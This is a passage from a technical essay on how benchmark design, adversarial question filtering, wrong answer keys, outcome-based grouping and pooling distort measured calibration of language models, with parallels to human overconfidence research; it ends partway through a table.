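o3 did not do significantly better than random numbers, and the other three did much worse. Random numbers are also a weak standard. If o3 had given 50% confidence to every question, its error would have been about 30.

Han and colleagues also plotted o3's calibration curve. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale, but its accuracy did not clearly rise with confidence. The low error came mainly from reporting lower confidence on questions that models usually get wrong.

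The published errors are slightly too small to be the RMS gap over all answers. An RMS error can't be smaller than the overall gap, but o1's published error is 83 points and its overall gap is 85. The random baseline is also low, at 36 for o3's answers, when evenly spread random confidence should give an error of about 41. Leaving some of the most confident answers out of the calculation would lower both figures. The discrepancy of a few points is too small to matter for gaps as large as o1's, but it's as large as the difference between o3 and random confidence.

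### How strong the selection would have to be

The odds formula from the first section gives the retention ratio that would lower a calibrated model's accuracy to the observed level. If we treat mean confidence as a single value, o1's ratio is (0.080 ÷ 0.920) ÷ (0.93 ÷ 0.07), or about 1/150, so wrong answers would have to be retained at about 150 times the rate of right ones. For o3, the factor is only about 5.

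A factor of 150 is possible for o1 because the designers used it as a filter. They removed the exact-answer questions it solved, so nearly all its right answers came from second attempts. If it corrected 8% of its failures on the second attempt, it would score 8% even if it had been right on 93% of all the questions writers tried.

But a calibrated o1 would have failed too few questions. A calibrated model with 93% confidence is wrong on 7% of questions. If o1 got 92% of the 13,000 surviving questions wrong, as it did on the final set, it had about 12,000 wrong answers. At a 7% error rate, that many wrong answers would take 171,000 attempts, more than twice the number Phan and colleagues logged. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

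| Model | How many times as readily wrong answers must survive | Attempts needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 150 | 171,000 |
| o3-mini | 155 | 281,000 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 46,000 |
| o3 | 5 | 23,000 |

With only about 70,000 attempts and 12,000 wrong answers, o1 can have been right at most 83% of the time at 93% confidence. So the filter may have produced most of o1's 85-point gap, but at least 10 points existed before filtering. For o3-mini, at least 12 points did. The calculation assumes that each model's accuracy and confidence on the final questions are typical of all 13,000. Spreading the wrong answers over several confidence values with the same mean only raises the number of attempts needed.

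This shows overconfidence on the questions that writers submitted, not on expert questions in general. The writers wanted questions that the models would fail, and many probably dropped ideas that looked too easy without trying them on the models. We can't tell from the number of logged attempts how strong this earlier selection was.

o3 was not a filter, so its right answers could disappear only through errors it shared with the filters. A ratio of 1/5 would result if at least one filter solved 90% of the questions that o3 got right and 50% of those it got wrong, among questions where o3 was equally confident. This seems possible, especially since four of the six filters came from OpenAI as well. The single-value calculation understates what is needed, however. If o3's confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1, an accuracy of 20% requires a factor of about 8.

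The shape of o3's curve is harder to explain. With a constant ratio of 1/5, a calibrated model's accuracy would still rise steeply, from 5% at a confidence of 0.2 to about 64% at 0.9. For accuracy to stay near 20%, the ratio would have to fall from 1 at a confidence of 0.2 to 1/36 at 0.9. Selection could well be stronger at high confidence, because the filters would solve most questions that are easy and leave those that only look easy. But to reach 1/36, they would have to solve at least 97% of the questions that o3 answered correctly with 90% confidence. Poor discrimination by o3 is a simpler explanation for most of the flatness.

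### Do models fail the same questions?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, provides evidence on both repeated and shared failures. It contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each group of four prompts consists of an original question and three close variants. Each original had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each, and at least three of four people had to solve it.

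This filter is much weaker than HLE's, because a question passes if it produces a single failure in 20 attempts. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of passing. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the collection ended, and the best five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The benchmark measures how reliably models answer but doesn't record their confidence, so it has no calibration error. Its designers warn that it is not a uniform sample of everyday questions.

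Its results show that a strong model can repeat nearly all its failures. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single attempts, and it would fail about 2.1% of prompts even with four attempts at each. So after failing a prompt once, it will fail again more than nine times in ten. It would score below 10% on a benchmark made only of its own failures, despite scoring 98% on the full set. o1's score of 8% on HLE is therefore unsurprising, since o1 was used to filter the questions.

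Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average. That share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the group. In one group of four spatial puzzle variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts.

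Filtering distorts measured calibration when models fail the same one of several near-identical prompts. If a model is equally confident on four such prompts, and a filter keeps only the one that most models fail, the filter removes right answers and keeps wrong ones of the same confidence. This can happen even if the model was not used for filtering.

HLE's first results are consistent with this, but they can't prove it. The four models that had filtered every question had calibration errors between 83 and 89, while four models that had not filtered any had errors between 73 and 87. One of them, Grok 2, got only 3.0% of the questions right. Scores on the surviving questions can't show whether Grok 2 shared the filtering models' errors or the questions were hard for every model of that generation.

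### Current figures

Models now answer far more HLE questions correctly. In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second-place model had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy, 46.4%, but an error of 51.

The leaderboard doesn't list mean confidence, but the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the RMS error. Mean confidence is therefore at most about 94% for the top model, 67% for the second and 97% for Gemini. At these limits, the models could be calibrated on the unfiltered questions only if wrong answers survived filtering about 12, 2 and 44 times as readily as right ones, respectively. For the second model, a factor of 2 requires only a modest overlap between its errors and those of the 2024 filter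 models. If Gemini's mean confidence was close to its limit, calibration would again require far more attempts than the writers made, with about 270,000 needed.

Two models with nearly equal accuracy on the same questions can thus have very different calibration errors. The filter could affect them differently, because they may get different questions right. But the models must have given very different confidences, which is enough to explain the 31-point difference in error without a selection effect.

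In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety replaced some easy questions with harder ones in a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the benchmark for future models. If "easy" meant that current models could solve them, this was another round of adversarial filtering, and calibration errors on the new version are not comparable with those on the old one.

### Wrong answer keys

Adversarial filtering also concentrates questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and the filtering models solve 80% of the others. The models appear to fail all 300, so these stay in the set with 1,940 sound questions. The share of questions with wrong official answers rises from 3% to 13%. A model that answers these questions correctly and confidently is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident.

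HLE's reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. After several rounds of corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar rate for physics, with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 questions.

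Errors in the answer keys are too rare to explain the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong and o1 had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would rise from 8% to 23%, still 70 points below its confidence. Selection from the 70,000 logged attempts could explain the gap only if o1 were right on about 62% of the surviving questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked every question and tried to repair the faulty ones. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

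| Model | Accuracy before → after | Calibration error before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 |

The calibration error fell by between an eighth and a fifth for all seven models with listed results. Most of the error remained, though some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong answer keys.

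The change was much larger on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the answer or the wording. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. A question with a wrong key could pass the filter even if the models used for filtering answered it correctly, so the filter did not select against correct answers to such questions. Once corrected, they should be closer to the questions that writers originally submitted. Models got 43% to 52% of them right but still had calibration errors between 27 and 47, so neither wrong keys nor the filter is likely to account for all the overconfidence.

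The repairs could also favour the models. Zhai and colleagues used model answers as supporting evidence when looking for errors and proposing corrections, although human experts made the final decisions. If the corrected answer keys agree with the models too often as a result, the true calibration errors on the repaired questions are probably larger than the published ones.

### The dispute over human overconfidence

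Psychologists had a similar argument about people, who in many experiments were more confident than accurate when answering general-knowledge questions. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting objected in 1991 that the experimenters had chosen questions on which sensible rules of thumb fail. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top league. This usually works, so high confidence is reasonable, but it fails on a quiz with too many exceptions. Overconfidence disappeared when the three researchers drew the cities at random, but remained large on a conventional set of chosen questions.

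Peter Juslin supported this explanation in 1994. He compared questions that people had picked informally with questions drawn at random, and found overconfidence mainly on the picked questions. Those questions had a retention ratio, as defined in the first section, below 1, even though nobody had deliberately removed the questions that people got right.

Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler, Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky replied in 1996 that selection could not be the whole explanation, because people were also overconfident in studies with randomly chosen items. In one such study, reported in 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare randomly paired US states. People were especially overconfident about high-school graduation rates, which they knew little about.

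The two sets of results are compatible. Random sampling removes the distortion from choosing the questions, but people can still be overconfident about the topic the questions represent. Researchers also still have to choose which topic to sample from. A random sample of city comparisons can't show whether people are calibrated about graduation rates, and a random sample of everyday requests to a chatbot wouldn't show whether it is calibrated on research-level chemistry.

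When researchers compare people with models, it matters whose mistakes guided the choice of questions. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used 243 trivia questions by expert writers, each a series of clues that become easier. While writing, they could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They were told to keep its guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and clues that produced confident wrong guesses were welcome. In live competitions against 17 human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave wrong answers more often than the people, and *GRACE* concludes that humans are generally better calibrated.

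The design favours the humans. The question writers looked for confident errors by a model and made sure that people could follow the clues. If they had looked for questions that fool people, the result might have been the reverse. Sung and colleagues also used older questions, which had not been filtered this way, to set the confidence threshold at which each model would answer. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will be too low for questions on which confident guesses tend to be wrong. The models may still be worse calibrated than people, but a fair comparison would need questions chosen without regard to either side's mistakes.

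### Should models recognise hard questions?

Phan and colleagues expect HLE's difficulty to lower accuracy, and argue that models should respond by "recognizing their uncertainty". On this view, a calibrated model would lower its confidence on hard questions, so the filter does not excuse miscalibration.

If the claim is only about HLE, it is right. The gap exists on those questions, apart from the part caused by wrong answer keys, and anyone who asks similar questions should distrust a confidence of 93%. But a model can be calibrated on a wider population of questions and still show this gap on HLE. The model can infer from the text that a question about hummingbird tendons is obscure, but not that several other models have failed it. Among questions that look equally hard, the filter keeps those with more wrong answers, and a model without information about the filter can't allow for this.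 With that information and a ratio of 1/150, the model should lower a confidence of 93% to 8%.

To see how far models do respond to difficulty, we can compare HLE with an easy test. Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that models almost always solve:

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8k → HLE | Mean confidence, GSM8k → HLE |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96% → 8% | 100% → 93% |
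| o3-mini | 96% → 13% | 100% → 96% |
| o4-mini | 97% → 18% | 99% → 77% |
| o3 | 97% → 20% | 84% → 55% |

o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its confidence by only 7. It's hard to believe that expert questions from more than a hundred subjects looked almost as easy to solve as school mathematics, so Phan and colleagues' criticism fits o1 and o3-mini well. o4-mini and o3 lowered their confidence by 22 and 29 points, which is a clear response to difficulty but still far too small for HLE.

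Part of o3's lower confidence was unrelated to question difficulty. On GSM8k, it was underconfident by 13 points. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its mean confidence on GSM8k rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although its accuracy hardly changed and it didn't give the explanations. A model that reports lower confidence on every question will have a lower calibration error on HLE but a higher one on easy questions. A low calibration error on HLE, such as the current second-placed model's 20, is therefore good evidence that a model recognises hard questions, but only if the same model is confident on easy ones.

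The rejected questions would provide a better test. Evaluators could draw a random sample from all the logged attempts, correct the answer keys, and ask a model that had not been used to filter the questions for its answers and confidence. If the model was calibrated on this sample but overconfident on the questions that passed the filter, the filter would have caused the difference. If it was overconfident on the whole sample, as the number of attempts implies for o3-mini, the miscalibration would be genuine for the questions that experts submitted.

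## Sorting answers by difficulty or by correctness

Evaluators can distort a calibration curve without removing any answers if they use the outcomes to group them. They might compare hard questions with easy ones, or look only at a model's mistakes. A calibrated model will then show gaps between confidence and accuracy within the groups, even though it has none overall.

### Groups made from the outcomes

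Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.8 confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Among its right answers, accuracy is 100%, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −0.2. Among its wrong answers, accuracy is zero and the gap is +0.8. Treating these gaps as miscalibration would be an obvious mistake, and sorting questions by how hard they proved to be is a milder version of it.

Say an evaluator asks each question five times, and the model has exactly an 80% chance of being right on every attempt. No question is harder than any other, but luck makes some of them look harder:

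| Right answers out of 5 | Share of questions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 100% | −0.20 |
| 4 | 41% | 80% | 0 |
| 3 or fewer | 26% | 55% | +0.25 |

An evaluator who calls the first group easy and the last group hard will report that the model is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. The "hard" group contains 18% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones, a retention ratio of about 0.31.

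The evaluator can reveal the error by sorting the questions by the first five attempts and measuring accuracy on five new ones. All three groups then score 80% on average, and the gaps disappear.

Gaps between confidence and accuracy persist in new samples if the questions really differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being correct on half of the questions and a 65% chance on the other half, but gives a confidence of 0.8 on all of them. It is calibrated over the whole set, but in every new sample its confidence will be about 0.15 too low on the easy half and 0.15 too high on the hard half. The gap on the hard half is genuine miscalibration if the claim is about that half alone. Users can act on that claim only if they can recognise a hard question before they know the answer, so it's best to define difficulty by something fixed in advance, such as the level of an exam.

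### How confident were the wrong answers?

A calibrated model can make a large share of its errors with high confidence. People who worry about confident mistakes often report this share. Suppose a calibrated model gives 900 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 50%. It will get about 45 of the first group wrong and 50 of the second, so it made about 47% of its errors with high confidence, and its mean confidence when wrong is 71%.

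On average, n calibrated answers with confidence p include n × (1 − p) errors, so the share of errors made with high confidence depends heavily on how many answers the model gives with high confidence. A calibrated model that gives 900 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 50% makes about 95 errors, 47% of them with high confidence. A more capable calibrated model that gives 990 answers at 95% and 10 at 50% makes about 43% fewer errors, but it makes 91% of them with high confidence. A model that gives 50% confidence on every question and gets only 10% right makes no high-confidence errors, yet it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

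Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about a collection of synthetic financial documents. The models answered each question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the harder of two conditions, the documents they needed were mixed with irrelevant ones. Of the 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above.

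From his results for each range of confidence, we can calculate how many errors calibrated models would have made. The six models gave 659 answers with confidence of 80% or above, averaging 95%, and 64 answers with lower confidence. Calibrated answers with the same confidences would include about 62 errors, 35 of them (56%) at 80% or above. A high share of confident errors was therefore to be expected even without overconfidence. The models' 82% accuracy on those 659 answers, 13 points below their mean confidence, is better evidence of overconfidence.

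The share of confident errors can also rank models in the wrong order:

| Model | Errors at 80 or above | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 89% | 81% | +0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15 of 32 (47%) | 85% | 74% | +0.11 |

GLM-5.3 has the larger share of confident errors but the smaller gap. With so few questions, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

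Even the 13-point gap depends on the scoring, and much of it may reflect grading errors rather than overconfidence. The grading software rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". After a provisional re-scoring, the share of errors with a confidence of 80 or above fell to about 50%. Only 47 errors originally had a confidence below 80. If the re-scoring only turned wrong answers into right ones, at most about 47 errors can remain at 80 or above, which would put accuracy there at about 93% and reduce the gap to 2 points. The gap is probably somewhat larger, because Sánchez reviewed 34 of the answers changed to right and found 4 of the changes too lenient.

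Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that also depends on the outcome. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and counts the share on which the model guessed instead of declining. Consider two calibrated models that answer whenever their confidence is above 0.5:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with confidence 0.9 (answered) | 400 | 900 |
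| Questions with confidence 0.1 (declined) | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 90 |
| Hallucination rate | 40 ÷ 640 = 6% | 90 ÷ 190 = 47% |

Both models follow the same rule, and 10% of the answers each one gives are wrong. Model B has the higher rate because it can answer more questions correctly and so declines less often. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer, which is useful for comparing models of similar accuracy. It can't show whether a model is calibrated, because it doesn't use confidence.

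### Noisy reports look too bold and too cautious

By the early 1990s, psychologists had two sets of findings about human judgment that seemed to contradict each other. The probabilities people gave were too cautious in studies of how they revise their opinions, but too extreme in studies of calibration. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. Judgments tended to look underconfident when grouped by the true probability of the event, and overconfident when grouped by stated confidence. The three psychologists then reproduced both effects with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

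Suppose 600 events each have a probability of 0.9, another 600 each have 0.5, and another 600 each have 0.1. A forecaster knows all these probabilities but reports the right one only 70% of the time, and otherwise reports one of the other two at random.

| Value | How often the event happens when the forecaster reports this value | Mean report when this is the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 0.72 |
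| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.28 |

The forecaster reports 0.9 for 600 events, of which 420 have a true probability of 0.9, 90 have 0.5 and 90 have 0.1. The event happens in 378 + 45 + 9 = 432 of these cases, or 72%, so the reports of 0.9 are overconfident by 18 points. But if an evaluator instead selects the 600 events whose true probability is 0.9, the average report is 0.72, and the same forecaster looks underconfident by 18 points.

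Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, distinguish two types of calibration. The first is the usual sense, which calibration curves test and which matters to someone who relies on the forecasts. The second requires that events with a true probability of 0.9 receive an average confidence of 0.9. Most evaluators can test only the first, because true probabilities are usually unknown.

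Random error in the reports is therefore genuine miscalibration for anyone who relies on them. A person who acts on a report of 0.9 expects to be wrong 10% of the time but is wrong 28% of the time, even if the forecaster privately knew the right probability. The gap would be an artifact only if the claim were about the forecaster's private judgments.

The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because averaging repeated reports removes independent errors but not a steady bias. It also matters to psychologists, who want to know whether people are biased towards certainty. Harvey (1997) objects that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain.

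The two ways of grouping can disagree even when difficulty is easy to see. Budescu and Johnson reanalysed an experiment in which 45 people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball from 12 places on a court. They used a statistical model to estimate each throw's chance of success, since nobody threw often enough from one place to measure it directly. People lowered their confidence for long throws, but among throws with the same stated confidence, the longer ones were still less likely to go in, so people were more overconfident at longer distances. When Budescu and Johnson instead compared confidence with the estimated chance at each distance, the tendency to overestimate shrank with distance for throws from the side.

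### The hard-easy effect in people

In many experiments, people have been overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that three statistical problems can produce it without any bias in how people think:

- Measured accuracy enters the comparison twice, once as the measure of difficulty and once as part of the gap. An unlucky run of wrong answers makes questions look harder and people look more overconfident, as in the example with five attempts.
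- The confidence scale has ends. On a question with two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so people who get everything right can't be overconfident. Random errors near either end can only push a report towards the middle.
- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so confidence changes less than accuracy does. As *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains, it is easier to underestimate an extremely good performance than to overestimate it, and the reverse holds for an extremely bad one.

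Juslin and colleagues collected results from 130 groups of participants who had answered two-option questions on general knowledge. Of these groups, 35 had questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of large German cities. Juslin and colleagues measured the hard-easy effect by the slope of the gap (confidence minus accuracy) against accuracy. A slope of −1 would mean that confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 would mean that it changes as much as accuracy does. The slope was −0.53 for the randomly drawn questions and −0.72 for the others.

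They then corrected 17 of their own data sets for the first two problems. To keep the same chance errors from affecting both measures, they measured accuracy on one part of each data set and the gap on the other. To correct for the effect of the ends of the scale, they estimated the random error in people's reports and calculated how much of the slope it would produce.

| Correction | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
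|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | −0.94 to −0.32 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 | −0.72 to −0.10 |
| Accuracy entering twice | −0.42 | −0.69 to −0.15 |
| Both | −0.20 | −0.47 to 0.07 |

With both corrections, the predicted gap was only +0.03 on questions that people got right half the time and −0.06 on questions they always got right. The interval for the slope includes zero, but it also includes a slope almost as steep as the one for the uncorrected random samples. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

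A simpler comparison, which needs no correction, supports the same conclusion. When they sorted all 130 results by mean confidence instead of accuracy, neither slope differed reliably from zero. For the randomly drawn questions, the gaps were scattered around zero at every level of confidence. For the others, people were overconfident by about 9 points at every level, which fits the explanation that how those questions were chosen had lowered accuracy.

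The third problem is harder to dismiss as an artifact. If people are reliably worse at one topic than another but about equally confident on both, the gaps between confidence and accuracy will reappear in every new sample. Juslin and colleagues call this effect "more genuine" than the others, although they doubt that it reveals a bias in thinking.

### Question sets of different difficulty

Language models show large hard-easy effects between question sets. In the preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, for which they had committed to their main analyses in advance, the overall gap of 9 points across 11 models hides large differences. Two of the six sets show how little confidence followed accuracy:

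| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +0.25 |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT, a US college admission test | 82% | 94% | −0.12 |

The models were slightly more confident on the set where they did far worse. A 36-point difference in accuracy is too large to be luck, so the artifact in the five-attempt example can't fully explain this result. But the two sets also differ in subject and format, so the models may have misjudged logic puzzles for reasons other than difficulty.

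In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three older models questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each at high school, college and expert level. These levels don't depend on the models' answers, but they track difficulty only roughly, since the models sometimes did better on college questions than on high school ones. The models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does.

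Xu and colleagues also tried asking each model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without having it answer them in the same prompt. This table compares the ECE, in percentage points, with that of the usual method, in which the model gives an answer and its confidence together:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, usual method | ECE, confidence asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
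| Llama 3 70B, college biology | 90% | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, expert chemistry | 31–34% | 50.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, college biology | 95–96% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, expert chemistry | 35–38% | 48.5 | 16.1 |

Asking separately made Llama less confident overall, which helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. GPT-4o became better at telling hard questions from easy ones. An evaluator who tested only expert questions would have seen a large improvement in both models and missed this difference between them.

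### Difficulty taken from life tables

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. In this question set, models guess a person's age at death to within a given margin. The researchers used life tables from the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age, to calculate the probability that each guess is right.

Let q(i) be the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age, and S(i) the chance that the person in the question lives to age i. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the probability that it is right is

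S(k − r) × q(k − r) + … + S(k + r) × q(k + r),

with one term for each age in the range. S(i) is the product of the chances of surviving each year between the person's current age and i. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus this probability for the best possible guess.

This design avoids the first statistical problem because difficulty depends only on the person's age and sex and the allowed margin, not on how the models did. Accuracy is a calculated probability, so luck can't make a question look hard. Age, sex and margin are all in the question, so the model has all the information that determines the difficulty.

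The hard-easy effect still appeared. When the margin grew from 1 year to 20, the models' mean confidence rose by 46 points, but their probability of being right rose by 82. For a user who asks for a guess within one year, the 25-point overconfidence is genuine, because the user knows the margin before asking.

Michael and colleagues measured the effect for each model as the slope of its gap against difficulty. A model that guessed as well as possible but always gave the same confidence would have a slope of 1, and one that adjusted its confidence fully would have a slope of 0. The sign is reversed from the human studies because the gap is plotted against difficulty instead of accuracy. The last column of the table gives the share of responses in which another model, as judge, found clear use of specific values from the life tables.

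| Model | Mean confidence | Probability of being right | Slope | Confidences that are multiples of 5% | Clear use of table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 | 29% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 | 18% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 54% | 0.18 | 90% | 0% |
| o3 | 54% | 54% | 0.19 | 70% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 | 99% | 0% |
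| **Chat models** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 54% | 0.19 | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 53% | 0.78 | 100% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 54% | 0.87 | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 48% | 0.94 | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The probabilities of being right are nearly the same for all models except the smallest, so the differences in slope come almost entirely from differences in confidence.

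The effect can be present even when the overall gap is near zero. Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident by only 4 points across all its answers, but its slope was the steepest among the reasoning models.

Rounding can't explain the effect. Chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers and reasoning models in 61%, but rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also rounded nine times in ten, but its slope was only 0.18.

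Random error in the reports, as in the model of Erev and colleagues, could contribute to the gap, because it pulls average confidence towards the middle of the scale. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If some reports were random numbers from 0 to 100% and the rest were correct, 61% of reports would have to be random on the hardest questions to produce the observed average, but only 27% on the easiest. The models must also have been too confident in general or have made more reporting errors on hard questions. The gap would still be genuine for users either way, because they see only the reports.

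The models may also have seen the life tables in training. This would make it easier to give the right confidence, so it might explain why some models show so little of the hard-easy effect, though not why the effect exists. Three of the four models that used table values most often were reasoning models. When Michael and colleagues excluded responses that showed any sign of this, the average slopes hardly changed, at 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. But this left only 35 to 45 responses each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's slope rose to 0.41. The two Claude Sonnet models provide better evidence, with 692 and 483 responses left and slopes of 0.18 and 0.26. Their confidence followed difficulty much more closely than that of most chat models, apparently without help from memorised tables.

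## Pooling different kinds of questions

If a model is calibrated on every kind of question, pooling them can't create a gap between confidence and accuracy. But pooling can hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence on law questions and underconfidence on biology questions. If a model has such errors, pooling can also reverse the slope of its calibration curve or make the worse of two models look better.

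### What pooling can reverse

Suppose a confidence bin contains answers from several groups of questions. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the groups' shares of the bin, and g₁, g₂ and so on their gaps in it. Then

pooled gap = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

The pooled gap in a bin is a weighted average of the group gaps, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every group is overconfident in a bin, the pooled curve is too. Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses in the total, therefore can't change the sign of a gap within a bin.

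Like merging bins, pooling groups can lower ECE but never raise it. If all groups use the same bins,

pooled ECE ≤ (share of group 1 × ECE of group 1) + (share of group 2 × ECE of group 2) + …

The two sides are equal only if no bin combines gaps of opposite sign. At least one group must have an ECE at least as high as the pooled one, but groups can have high ECEs even when the pooled ECE is low.

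Two models can answer the same questions equally well and still be ranked in the wrong order. In this example, half the questions come from each group:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: confidence and accuracy | 0.65 and 60% | 0.70 and 60% |
| Group 2: confidence and accuracy | 0.85 and 80% | 0.70 and 80% |
| Pooled ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average ECE of the two groups | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.2025 | 0.2100 |

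Model A is overconfident by 5 points in both groups. Model B is overconfident by 10 points in one group and underconfident by 10 in the other, but it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, so these errors cancel when the groups are pooled. B therefore has the lower pooled ECE, even though A has the lower ECE in each group and the lower Brier score. B's confidence is correct for someone who asks an even mix of questions and can't tell the groups apart, but anyone who asks only about group 1 would be better off with A.

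If two models answer different mixes of questions, Simpson's paradox can occur. Suppose model C is overconfident by 5 points on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, and model D by 10 and 25. If 80% of C's questions are hard but only 20% of D's are, C is overconfident by 17 points overall and D by 13, so C looks worse although it is better calibrated on both kinds of question. Testing both models on the same questions prevents this reversal. Matching models by accuracy can also reverse a ranking, for other reasons.

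Pooling can even make accuracy appear to fall as confidence rises. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 in one group, where it is right 15 points more often than it expects. In a second group of the same size, they are spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9, and it is right 15 points less often. Within each group, accuracy rises by one point for every point of confidence, so the slope is 1. The slope of the best straight line through all the answers is the covariance of confidence and accuracy divided by the variance of confidence:

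(0.0033 − 0.0050) ÷ (0.0033 + 0.0100) = −0.125.

In both brackets, the first number comes from differences within the groups and the second from differences between them. The second group has a higher mean confidence than the first (0.8 versus 0.6) but a lower accuracy (65% versus 75%), and this difference between the groups outweighs the positive slopes within them. With groups like these, the pooled slope becomes negative once the first group's underconfidence and the second group's overconfidence each exceed 13.3 points.

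In this example, pooling hides no error, since the groups occupy different parts of the scale and the pooled ECE is 0.15. But the pooled results could wrongly suggest that the model's confidence is useless. If a company accepted only answers above 0.7, 65% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 75% of the rejected ones. Separate thresholds for the two groups would solve the problem, because confidence is informative within each.

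### Cancellation and dilution in practice

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the number of options determines the direction of the error. The paper tests Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options supplied by the user. These are its three largest groups of questions:

| Type of question | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
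| Choice between 3 to 5 options | 681 | 63% | 69% | −0.05 |
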